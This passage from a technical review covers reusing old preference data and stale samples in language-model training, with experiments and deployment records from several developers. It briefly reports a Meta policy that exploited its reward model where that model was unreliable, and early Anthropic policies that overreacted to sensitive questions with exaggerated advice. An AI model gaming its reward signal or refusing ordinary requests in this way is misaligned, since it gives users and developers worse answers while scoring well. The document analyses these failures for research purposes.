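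The objection applies less to preference data because training is usually short. Dou and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass through the data, and Zhou and colleagues trained their policies for one or two. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that weights can still affect how well a model generalises after finitely many training steps. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports strong results from weighting whole responses in supervised fine-tuning. A developer who makes many passes over a small old log has more reason to worry, and can check by comparing the weighted and unweighted reward models on current pairs during training.

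### Logs from several past models

The methods that use explicit probability ratios divide by the probability under a single old model, although several models wrote the responses in some of the datasets. Ackermann and colleagues leave data from several policies to future work. The simplest extension is to weight each record by the model that produced it, but this ignores the chance that another version could have written the same pair. Multiple importance weighting can use the whole pool instead. One standard form is

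$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1,y_2\mid x)}{\sum_j s_j\,\pi_j(y_1,y_2\mid x)},$$

where $s_j$ is the share of the log that came from version $j$.

Record 3 in the six-comparison log had a weight of 8, because its probability was 0.01 under v1 and 0.08 under v3. Suppose its probability under v2 was 0.03. Half the log came from v1, a third from v2 and a sixth from v3, so the pooled probability is 0.028 and the weight falls to 2.8. Unlike truncation, pooling reduces the weight without adding bias.

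*Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies multiple importance weighting to samples from several past policies, but for reinforcement learning rather than preference comparisons. It describes using the same coefficient for every policy as the simplest choice, but inefficient.

*Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on advertising, uses a log from one system to train a single reward model for a mixture of several candidate systems. A language model developer could similarly train a reward model for a mixture of the current policy and those expected later in training, so that the reward model needs refitting less often.

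*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) studies a setting closer to a pooled preference log. It weights human comparisons from different sources to improve a reward model on a chosen target dataset. If that dataset contained recent comparisons, the weights could in principle also reflect changes in judgement, which probability ratios cannot capture.

If some of the old models no longer exist, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish pairs in the pooled log from current pairs, then estimate the pooled weight from the classifier's predicted odds.

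## Reinforcement learning experiments with stale samples

The responses, prompts and judgements in a preference log can all go out of date, and real logs mix the three problems. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers separates them. The policy attempts a maths problem, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and the policy learns from the score. A response gets the same score whether the policy wrote it one update ago or a thousand, so researchers can vary its age while its label stays correct. Using older responses also speeds up training, because generating fresh ones is slow.

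The gaps between models in these experiments are much smaller than those between product releases. Most responses are between a few and about a thousand updates old and come from the same training run. None of the experiments reuse human judgements, and the policy learns directly from the responses, so the results are better evidence about direct training than about reward models. A method that fails on responses a hundred updates old is unlikely to work on a log from an earlier release, but success at that age is only weak evidence that it would work on such a log.

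### Staleness, clipping and truncated weights

Most of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. The policy generates several responses to each prompt. The advantage $A$ of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely.

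Staleness is the number of updates between the policy that generated a response and the policy being trained on it. Some studies instead report how many updates pass between refreshes of the policy that generates responses. With a refresh every 64 updates, responses are between 0 and 63 updates old.

The correction for staleness starts from the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability $q$ when sampled:

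$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. It replaces the objective $\rho_t A$ with

$$\min\big[\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big],$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response stops affecting training once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when sampled. A token in a bad response stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

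Truncated importance sampling instead keeps every token and caps its weight at $C$:

$$w_t = \min(\rho_t,\,C).$$

Capping the importance weights that correct for stale samples adds some bias but reduces variance, as it does in epidemiology. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that such corrections sometimes only delayed training collapse.

Using one importance ratio per token avoids the extreme weights of whole-response ratios, but it adds another bias because it doesn't account for whether the current policy would still generate the preceding text.

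### Accuracy at 4 to 16 updates

In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,600 updates, with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of responses. They compared GRPO with two variants: DAPO, which has a higher upper clipping bound, and GSPO, which uses one length-normalised ratio for the whole response. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with and without their proposed token acceptance test.

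| Method | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with acceptance test | 52.6% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| DAPO with acceptance test | 55.1% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| GSPO | 52.4% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| GSPO with acceptance test | 53.5% | 52.2% | 50.2% |

Accuracy was lower at 16 updates than at 4 in every row, but the drop was small for GRPO and not always steady. The choice of method mattered about as much as the age of the responses.

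The acceptance test is based on rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. At each position, $M$ is the largest ratio of current to old probability among the likely tokens. The test accepts the sampled token with probability $\rho_t/M$. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio $\rho_t$ as their weight.

Between 80% and 95% of tokens passed during the first 400 updates, even with 16 updates per batch. The average acceptance rate at a position is about $1/M$, so at a typical position no likely token's probability had risen by more than about 5% to 25%. These differences compound over a response. At 95% acceptance, only about 1 in 28,000 responses of 200 tokens would pass at every token. This helps explain why single-token ratios remain usable long after whole-response weights have become extreme.

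Accepted tokens alone follow the current policy's distribution, but the method mixes them with reweighted rejected tokens, so the result is not an exact correction. For example, if a token has become 25% more likely, and this is the largest increase at its position, the test always accepts it and its weight falls from 1.25 to 1. Some of the benefit may therefore come from pulling weights towards 1, as flattening and relative weights do.

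### Collapse at higher staleness

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates from each batch of responses instead of the usual 4. With ordinary clipping, more and more tokens fell outside the permitted range and accuracy levelled off early. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, so the old responses still contained useful information. However, training later collapsed.

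The researchers traced the collapse to wrong responses that the policy had stopped producing. In each wrong response, they looked for a token whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of what it was when the response was sampled. Removing only these tokens from training did not prevent the collapse, but removing the text that followed them did.

Suppose one token's ratio has fallen to 0.0001 and the next token's ratio is 0.9. GRPO still lowers the next token's probability at nearly full strength, although the current policy is only a ten-thousandth as likely to reach that token as the model that produced the sample. Many such updates change the model's behaviour after text it no longer generates, and this can also damage the text it still generates.

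The paper's method, Mu-GRPO, uses the wide clipping range and drops any wrong response that contains such a token. In effect, this trims the low end of the weights, where trimming loses little. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. M2PO, an earlier method, leaves out tokens with outlying ratios.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
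| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 points with the older responses. Mu-GRPO matched or beat GRPO with fresh responses on every model except Qwen3-Base-8B, and training took about a third less time on average. M2PO nearly matched training on fresh responses for Qwen3-Base-8B, so the old responses were still usable for that model. Tian and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same benchmarks, which can hide a collapse late in training.

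Generating new responses occasionally still helped. With the total fixed at 4,096 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 48.0% when the policy generated responses four times, but 45.7% when it generated them only once, at the start. The single-batch run most resembles training on responses logged from one old model, although its policy started as the same model that generated them.

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found that wrong responses can dominate training. Models write longer responses to difficult questions, so wrong answers contribute more tokens. Raising the upper clipping bound improved performance. Relaxing the lower bound, which lets training keep suppressing unlikely tokens from wrong responses, reduced performance and made the model's output lose variety faster.

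Training directly on old preference pairs may cause the same problem, because many rejected responses contain mistakes that the current model no longer makes. Zhou and colleagues' result with weighted DPO is consistent with this, since most of the gain came from giving less weight to pairs whose rejected response had become unlikely. The problem is probably smaller for DPO than for GRPO with a wide clipping range, because DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the policy strongly favours the chosen response.

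Importance weights do not always prevent collapse. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, refreshed the generating policy every 64 updates. In models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, two methods with token-level weights learned well at first and then lost much of their accuracy. Training stayed stable when they added a penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, though this method did worse without the weights.

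The number of updates since a sample was generated also doesn't fully measure how far the policy has moved. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the boundary between stable and collapsing runs depended on staleness multiplied by the learning rate, and was the same for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) describes a "staleness cliff", where training looks safe for most of the interval between refreshes and then fails. Sampling at a lower temperature delayed the failure but did not rule it out, so a test that stops early can miss it.

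### Selection by age

Dropping the oldest responses seems a simple way to avoid these problems, but age may be related to what the responses contain. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, studied asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the policy. A finished response waits in a pool until training uses it. Its average age therefore has two parts:

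$$\text{age} = \text{generation staleness} + \text{waiting staleness}.$$

Suppose the policy generates half of a response as version 100 and half as version 102, and training uses the response at version 106. When the response is finished, its tokens are one version old on average. It then waits four more versions, so its tokens are five versions old on average when training uses them. A hard problem usually needs a longer response, which takes more time to generate and so has higher generation staleness even if training uses it immediately.

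The PACE method drops responses when the pool grows too large. It counts waiting staleness in full but discounts generation staleness if the policy has changed little on the text already written. To measure this change, PACE averages the absolute changes in the log probabilities of the tokens written so far, then ranks the result against those for other recent responses. PACE counts 3% of the generation staleness if the change is larger than for 30% of recent responses, and almost all of it if the change is larger than for 70%.

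The table compares PACE with filtering by total age and with two baselines. Accuracy is the average over six maths competitions. The model in the last column could also run code.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-4B, maths with code |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses only | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, drop by total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

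Dropping samples by age worked much better than not filtering, and PACE added another two points. PACE also kept most of the speed of asynchronous training, taking about 28 seconds per update compared with 97 for training only on fresh responses.

Li, Ling and colleagues suggest that the age filter did worse than PACE because it removed harder problems. As evidence, they report that rewards late in training were higher with the age filter than with fresh responses only, as one would expect if the remaining problems were easier. They also found, in a separate test with a fixed policy, that prompts with lower accuracy tended to have older responses. They call the selection bias "potential", and neither observation is a direct count of the prompts that the filter removed. The two-point gap is also modest, given that each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run and the six competitions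 have only 250 problems in total.

*DORA* (2026) provides more direct evidence that age and difficulty are related. In logs of 365,120 responses, 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. The gap almost disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. On the easiest problems, both groups were correct 86.55% of the time. Harder problems had longer responses, which were more likely to finish after an update and so count as old.

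A hypothetical example shows how much filtering out old responses could change the data. Half the responses are to easy problems, where 90% are correct, and half are to hard ones, where 30% are correct. Of the responses to easy problems, 20% are old, compared with 60% of those to hard problems. Discarding the old responses cuts the share of hard problems from 50% to 33% and raises the share of correct responses from 60% to 70%. A developer watching only the average reward would see a ten-point improvement, although the policy has not changed.

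When comparisons are collected months apart, generation time hardly affects their age, but discarding them by date can still change the mix of data that remains. If an early project paid specialists to compare medical answers and later batches contain mostly casual chat, dropping the early batches removes most of the medical comparisons. Before discarding a batch, a developer can compare its topics, difficulty and response lengths with those of the remaining data. If some topics would nearly disappear, the developer can keep those records or collect new comparisons on the same prompts.

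### Errors in experimental setups

Small mistakes in a setup can reverse the ranking of methods for stale data. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, compared truncated importance sampling with SAN, a method that gives less weight to tokens the current policy finds unusually surprising. SAN needs no probabilities from the old policy, which would make it attractive for logs that lack them. It won every initial comparison, but Pan then found four errors:

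- The run with clipping compared the current policy with its own recalculated probabilities instead of those recorded at sampling. Every ratio was 1, so clipping never took effect.
- A script failed to pass the chosen data seeds to the runs with truncated weights, so all three used the same data order.
- In a second training program, the first 33 updates all used the same batch, although the log showed the intended ages.
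- Two variants of SAN used a different formula from the one in the draft paper.

The next table shows final accuracy on grade-school maths problems after Pan corrected the first two errors. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 100 updates. Each cell lists the accuracy for three data orders. SAN+ is a variant that also uses a fixed reference model.

| Method | Refresh every 64 updates | Refresh every 96 updates |
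|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.3%, 77.8%, 77.7% | 11.4%, 28.0%, 9.9% |
| Truncated weights | 76.3%, 78.5%, 80.8% | 76.4%, 78.1%, 78.5% |
| SAN+ | 79.1%, 79.2%, 78.4% | 77.3%, 75.2%, 77.2% |

Truncated weights made little difference at 64 updates but prevented a collapse at 96, and SAN+ no longer had a clear lead. In the second program, truncated weights had reduced the reward to almost zero in all four runs. Once every update used a new batch, runs with truncated weights reached about 68% accuracy, though SAN still scored 7 to 10 points higher.

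Truncation is less reliable on other tasks. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) trained on responses up to 63 updates old and found that truncated weights helped on one task but not on another. They warn that lower weights also reduce the effective learning rate, so a weighted run may be more stable only because it takes smaller steps.

The inactive clipping has a close equivalent in preference data. If a developer computes importance weights against a later checkpoint than the one that generated the old responses, the weights will be too close to 1, and the weighted run will differ little from an unweighted one. The developer could detect the mistake by comparing a sample of recalculated probabilities with those stored at collection.

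## Records from deployed systems

Companies that deploy language models have much larger logs than most experimenters, and several have described how they used old comparisons. They usually train the reward model on old and new comparisons together, but train the policy mainly on recent data. Few of them tested this approach against alternatives.

### Old and new comparisons at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this practice at Anthropic. The team collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The last column shows how often their final reward model, trained on all three stages, agreed with the judges on test comparisons from each stage.

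| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 67% |

In the last stage, they added each new batch of comparisons to the existing ones, then trained new reward models and a new policy. They wanted more comparisons between very good responses because their reward models had become unreliable at high scores. The final reward model gave the later responses higher scores. This is weak evidence of quality, since the policies in the last stage had been trained to score highly on earlier reward models, which were trained on much of the same data.

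Bai and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to the difficulty of choosing between two good responses. Only 19% of the helpfulness comparisons came from the last stage, so the reward model also had less training data on responses from that stage.

In the first test of the new data, crowdworkers clearly preferred policies trained with the last stage's comparisons, but these policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with identical settings and two datasets of equal size. One contained the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other contained about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

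Replacing two thirds of the oldest comparisons with later ones therefore improved the policy, and the amount of data does not explain the gain. Part of the gain might come from better judges, because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and its quality probably rose. The experiment had no policy trained only on the latest comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the remaining old ones helped. Wolf and colleagues compared a mixture with the newest batch alone, but with only 1,000 comparisons and much smaller models.

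When a log lacks good responses, policies trained with it can learn to overreact, as happened with the harmlessness data. The starting model produced 42,000 of the roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the policies from the last stage produced none. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had little to learn from.

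Bai and colleagues mainly blame the way they collected these comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which then became part of the conversation. The log therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful refusals. More comparisons of the same kind, old or new, would not have supplied the missing refusals.

### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

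Meta collected 1.4 million preference comparisons for Llama 2, a family of chat models released in 2023. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the 14th and last. The first seven batches made up only 20% of the total. In a log that grows this fast, the oldest comparisons have little influence if everything is kept, and discarding them barely reduces its size.

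The developers trained their reward models on the accumulated comparisons, together with public comparisons of other models' responses. They saw no harm from the public data and kept it in the hope that it would help the reward model generalise. They still considered it important to collect comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the responses change.

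As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between responses. The share of comparisons rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 weeks, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. This matters when a developer compares accuracy across batches, because reward models do much worse on close calls. On Meta's helpfulness test data, the final helpfulness reward model had the following accuracy:

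| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Suppose an early batch of comparisons is split equally among the four ratings, while a later batch is split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the clearest preferences to the closest. The same reward model would score 66% on the early batch and 62% on the later one, even if it judged both models' responses equally well. So some of the decline in accuracy on newer batches can come from closer comparisons. A developer who logs the strength of each preference can separate this effect from a decline in the reward model's ability to judge newer responses by comparing accuracy within each rating.

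The prompts also changed, partly because Meta asked annotators to start with simple ones and move on to harder ones. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens. More annotators joined over time, and existing ones became more familiar with the task. The age of a Llama 2 comparison is therefore related to many of its other properties, including prompt difficulty, response length and annotator experience.

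### Lost skills in Llama 2

Meta chose the policy's training data differently. For most of the project, it used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy learns to imitate it. Through the third version, Meta used only responses from the immediately preceding version.

The third version was better overall, but the developers noticed from reading its output that it had lost some abilities. For example, it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poetry. They then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this considerably improved performance and addressed the losses, but they give no figures.

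This is a reason to be careful about discarding old material by date, since the newest samples may contain few examples of a skill the model has begun to lose. But the recovered material consisted of selected responses for the policy to imitate, so the result doesn't show that DPO, which also trains on the rejected responses, would have benefited as much from old comparisons.

### Different rules for the reward model and DPO in Llama 3

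Meta post-trained Llama 3, released in 2024, in six rounds. In each round, the developers trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time. For DPO, they used mainly the latest batches, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so that the responses would be closer to the policy's current outputs.

This agrees with the experimental evidence that direct training depends more on which model wrote the responses. The Llama 3 developers also added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for making the chosen response more likely, partly to stop that response's probability from falling, which DPO otherwise allows. Recent comparisons alone were evidently not enough to prevent this.

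They filtered comparisons by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, as well as by age. Both the reward model and DPO used only comparisons in which the annotator rated that response "better" or "significantly better". If the responses became more alike over time, as they did for Llama 2, this filter would remove a larger share of the newer batches, and the reward model's training data would be older, on average, than the full log. A developer using this kind of filter should check how many comparisons remain from each model version.

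### Relabelling and training order in Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained in two stages. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which a group of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, with smaller batches and a maximum learning rate about a thirteenth of that in the first stage.

The labels could express degrees of preference. In the second stage, Cohere labeled the most reliable comparisons 0.999, meaning that the chosen response should win 99.9% of the time, and labeled reliable ties 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.999 corresponds to a difference of 6.9 points between the two responses' scores, and a label of 0.5 corresponds to equal scores. Some other labels reflected how strongly the annotator preferred a response. Cohere put comparisons in the first stage when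 the reward models' label contradicted the human annotation.

A developer could train the reward model on old comparisons first and on recent ones afterwards. The model would learn general features from the large old log, and the recent comparisons would have the last influence on its parameters. Developers could also use other models to relabel the old comparisons, which would update the judgements without paying annotators again. However, the new labels would repeat any errors the labelling models share, and those models may be least reliable on responses unlike the ones they were trained on.

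*Command A* does not provide direct evidence for this use, because Cohere separated the comparisons by quality, not age. The paper does report that Cohere refreshed the policy's data by generating new responses from the latest checkpoints, scoring them with a reward model, and building new preference pairs from the scores before training the models again. Cohere kept human-written responses for prompts that the models could not answer well. Old human judgements can therefore influence the policy through the reward model even when the old responses are no longer in the policy's training data.

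### Four reward models and four batches at Meta

The most detailed record comes from Nie and colleagues, who developed Meta's models for conversations with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between September and December 2024, they trained four reward models, each starting from Llama 3.1 70B and using all the comparisons collected so far. They tested every reward model on every batch of comparisons, including batches collected after it was trained.

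For static comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and judged the final responses. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
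| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

For interactive comparisons, annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged its responses after each turn. These were harder to predict:

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
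| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 65.0% |

The September reward model, trained only on older comparisons, had 72.5% accuracy on static comparisons from its own batch but 57.2% on those from the October batch. On interactive comparisons, its accuracy fell to chance in October. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points for static comparisons and 12 to 14 for interactive ones. A deployed reward model therefore needs recent comparisons, even when it has enough older ones to do well on older data.

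The combined score in the last column partly hides this problem. The September model scored 65.2% on all the static data but only 57.5% on the December batch. A developer who tracks only the average over the whole log would overestimate how well an old reward model judges current responses.

Adding new comparisons did not reduce the reward models' accuracy on old ones. The December model scored 74.2% on the September static batch, slightly above the September model's 72.5%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the batches were compatible, and they credit their decision to keep the annotation guidelines mostly unchanged. If the judgements in different batches had strongly contradicted each other, a model trained on all of them would probably have lost accuracy on some.

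But compatible batches may not improve each other's results. The December model learned from all four batches, so its 74.2% on the December batch could come almost entirely from the December comparisons. Comparing it with a reward model trained only on that batch would show how much the older batches contributed, but the table doesn't include one.

The rest of the table gives some indirect evidence that closeness in time matters. On the December static batch, adding the October comparisons to the September ones lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 55.5%, and then adding the November ones raised it to 61.9%. On interactive comparisons, the same additions raised accuracy from 51.3% to 52.1% and then to 54.6%. The November comparisons helped more than the October ones in both cases, but this could also reflect the size or content of the November batch.

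Accuracy on the newest batch in each model's training data also changed little as the log grew. For static comparisons, it was 72.5%, 72.1%, 72.5% and then 74.2%. If the old comparisons had greatly helped with new responses, accuracy should have risen more, unless later batches were harder. Later batches can be harder, as Llama 2's increasingly close comparisons show. The table is therefore stronger evidence that keeping old comparisons is harmless than that it is useful.

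### Age and familiarity in Meta's table

The drop on later batches stayed about the same over time. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on static batches collected one, two and three months later. Gradual drift would normally produce a steady decline, so the flat scores suggest that each batch had its own features, which a reward model learned only by training on that batch.

Some of those features may have little to do with the deployed model. If training and test comparisons in a batch come from the same conversations, the reward model can rely on shared characters, topics or wording. If they come from the same annotators, it can learn those annotators' preferences. Either would raise its accuracy on the batch it was trained on and make the next batch look more different than it is.

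Another experiment by Nie and colleagues gives a reason to consider this. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user traffic, and the researchers trained reward models on part of the data. On held-out pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Measured against labels from one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy went from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. These gains are far smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the table of batches.

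The two results are not directly comparable because they come from different samples and probably different amounts of data. Still, before concluding that a reward model is out of date, a developer should keep each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and include test judgements from some annotators who did not contribute to the training data. Testing on pairs where several annotators agree would also help, since noise in single judgements can hide real differences between reward models.

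### A user test of older prompts

Nie and colleagues compared old and new prompts as training data for reinforcement learning. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained two policies, one on prompts from conversations with the latest deployed model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. They then randomly assigned users to one of the two policies.

Engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among people who used the product, was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. Engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used it, was 1.6% higher. Meta's tests of whole new versions after the public launch had 95% margins of error of about 1 to 5 points for depth and 0.4 to 2.4 for breadth. In a test of similar size, the difference in depth would be far too large to be chance, but the one in breadth could be within the margin of error.

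The test concerns the prompts used for reinforcement learning. In this stage, each policy wrote new responses and a reward model scored them, so neither policy trained directly on old preference pairs. The result supports refreshing the prompts, but it does not show that old comparisons should be removed from the reward model's training data.

It does show one way an old log can affect a new policy. A prompt in this system includes the conversation so far, and the policy learns to write only the next response. An old prompt therefore contains responses from an old model, along with that model's habits.

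A policy can pick up such habits even when the reward model does not reward them. In another of Meta's experiments, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of the earlier turns. Comparisons from long conversations could have a similar effect in direct training, even if the final responses are good. Developers can reduce this effect by cleaning the earlier turns or by having the current model write new responses from the start of the conversation.

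Engagement is also a narrower goal than helpfulness or accuracy. People may spend more time with a model for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its answers, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other products.

### Overoptimisation in version 12

Adding recent comparisons did not prevent every failure. In November 2024, Meta released a twelfth version. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of tests on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the test with real users, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, only slightly more than the margin of error.

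Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model where it was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, as scored by the reward model, and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Their figures only partly support this limit. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic and version 14 had 68.1%, yet both clearly increased engagement.

The gap between the two kinds of traffic better distinguishes the failure, version 12, where it was 27 points, from version 14, where it was 11, and version 11, where it was 3. There are too few versions to treat this as a reliable rule, but it suggests testing a new policy on prompts from more than one source. A reward model trained on a large, mixed log can look accurate on average and still be easy to exploit on one part of it.

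### Old data elsewhere in Meta's training

Meta treated different parts of its old data differently. With each model update, the developers used the latest user traffic to rebuild the set of responses for the policy to imitate. They started each new policy from Llama 3.1 70B, much as Wolf and colleagues reset the policy each round. But they kept the original Llama 3.1 training data in the mixture, including its preference data for DPO, to maintain performance on general benchmarks.

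In this system, Nie and colleagues used DPO only on a limited set of comparisons, mostly for urgent fixes to safety and style, and used reinforcement learning to improve engagement. Old comparisons may be adequate for such fixes if they cover a behaviour that still needs correcting. The developers are describing their experience and do not report a test that left out the Llama 3.1 comparisons.

### Training on current feedback only

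A developer with enough users can avoid most of the problem by collecting new feedback continuously. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2026 that it updates its coding model about every five hours. For each update, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns them into rewards.

Cursor gives a mathematical reason for training its Tab model, which suggests code to programmers, on fresh data. The training method estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the average reward, and this estimate is unbiased only if the current policy produced the suggestions. The company therefore has to release each new checkpoint and wait for users to respond, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

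The feedback is implicit, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, and doesn't compare two responses. It costs little to collect, so there is little reason to reuse old records in place of new ones. But developers who pay annotators to compare long answers can't replace their records every few hours.

### The untested alternative

None of these developers reports training the same system with and without its old comparisons. Anthropic came closest, but its controlled experiment replaced only part of the old data. In the other records, several things changed along with the age of the comparisons. Between its September and December batches, for example, Meta deployed three new model versions and began letting characters add images without being asked.

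Developers who keep their old comparisons and report better models have shown that the practice can work, but not that it caused the improvement. Better base models, more annotators or new training methods could have produced the same result. Companies may also be less likely to report a practice that failed.

A developer with batches like Meta's could run the missing test by repeating Wolf and colleagues' comparison at full scale. It would train one reward model on all the batches, one on the newest batch alone, and one on a sample drawn from all the batches that is the same size as the newest.

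All three reward models should be tested on the same new comparisons, from conversations that none of them trained on. About 5,000 test comparisons would usually be enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy. The developer would then train a policy against each reward model and have human judges compare the policies' responses.

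## Studies of preferences and labelling rules that change

Meta's batches of comparisons stayed compatible while its annotation guidelines barely changed. When guidelines, annotators or facts do change, judges might now reverse the label on an old comparison, and importance weights cannot correct that label. For example, 80 of 100 judges might once have preferred a refusal to a direct answer, while only 30 of 100 would prefer it today when comparing the same two responses.

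$$\text{Old log, with any weight } w:\quad \frac{80w}{80w+20w} = 80\%$$

$$\text{Judges today:}\quad 30\%$$

The weight depends only on the prompt and responses, so it is the same for all 100 records and cancels out. A reward model fitted to these records scores the refusal 1.39 points above the answer, but the refusal should now score 0.85 points below the answer.

### Why labels change

New guidelines can reverse labels in a consistent pattern. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines labels in the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF that change under a different safety policy. The dataset's annotators could label a conversation safe despite a harmful prompt if the response did not enable harm. The other policy was stricter about enabling harm, and the reversed labels reflected this difference, not random noise. A reward model can learn such a pattern, so adding more old data would only teach it the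 withdrawn rule more thoroughly.

Rules also differ between stored datasets. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Unlike OpenAI's InstructGPT team, they did not select workers based on agreement with others.

Labels can change when new annotators apply the same guidelines. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups judged the same 209 pairs of responses, choosing the better response or calling the two equal. Trained in-house annotators agreed with an AI judge on 64% of pairs, while annotators hired from the general public agreed on 44%, so the two human groups disagreed with each other on at least 20% of pairs.

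Annotators' beliefs about the model also affect their preferences. Someone who expects it to make mistakes in long calculations may prefer a cautious response to an ambitious one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends regularly showing annotators typical behaviour from the current policy, so that their beliefs stay accurate as its abilities change.

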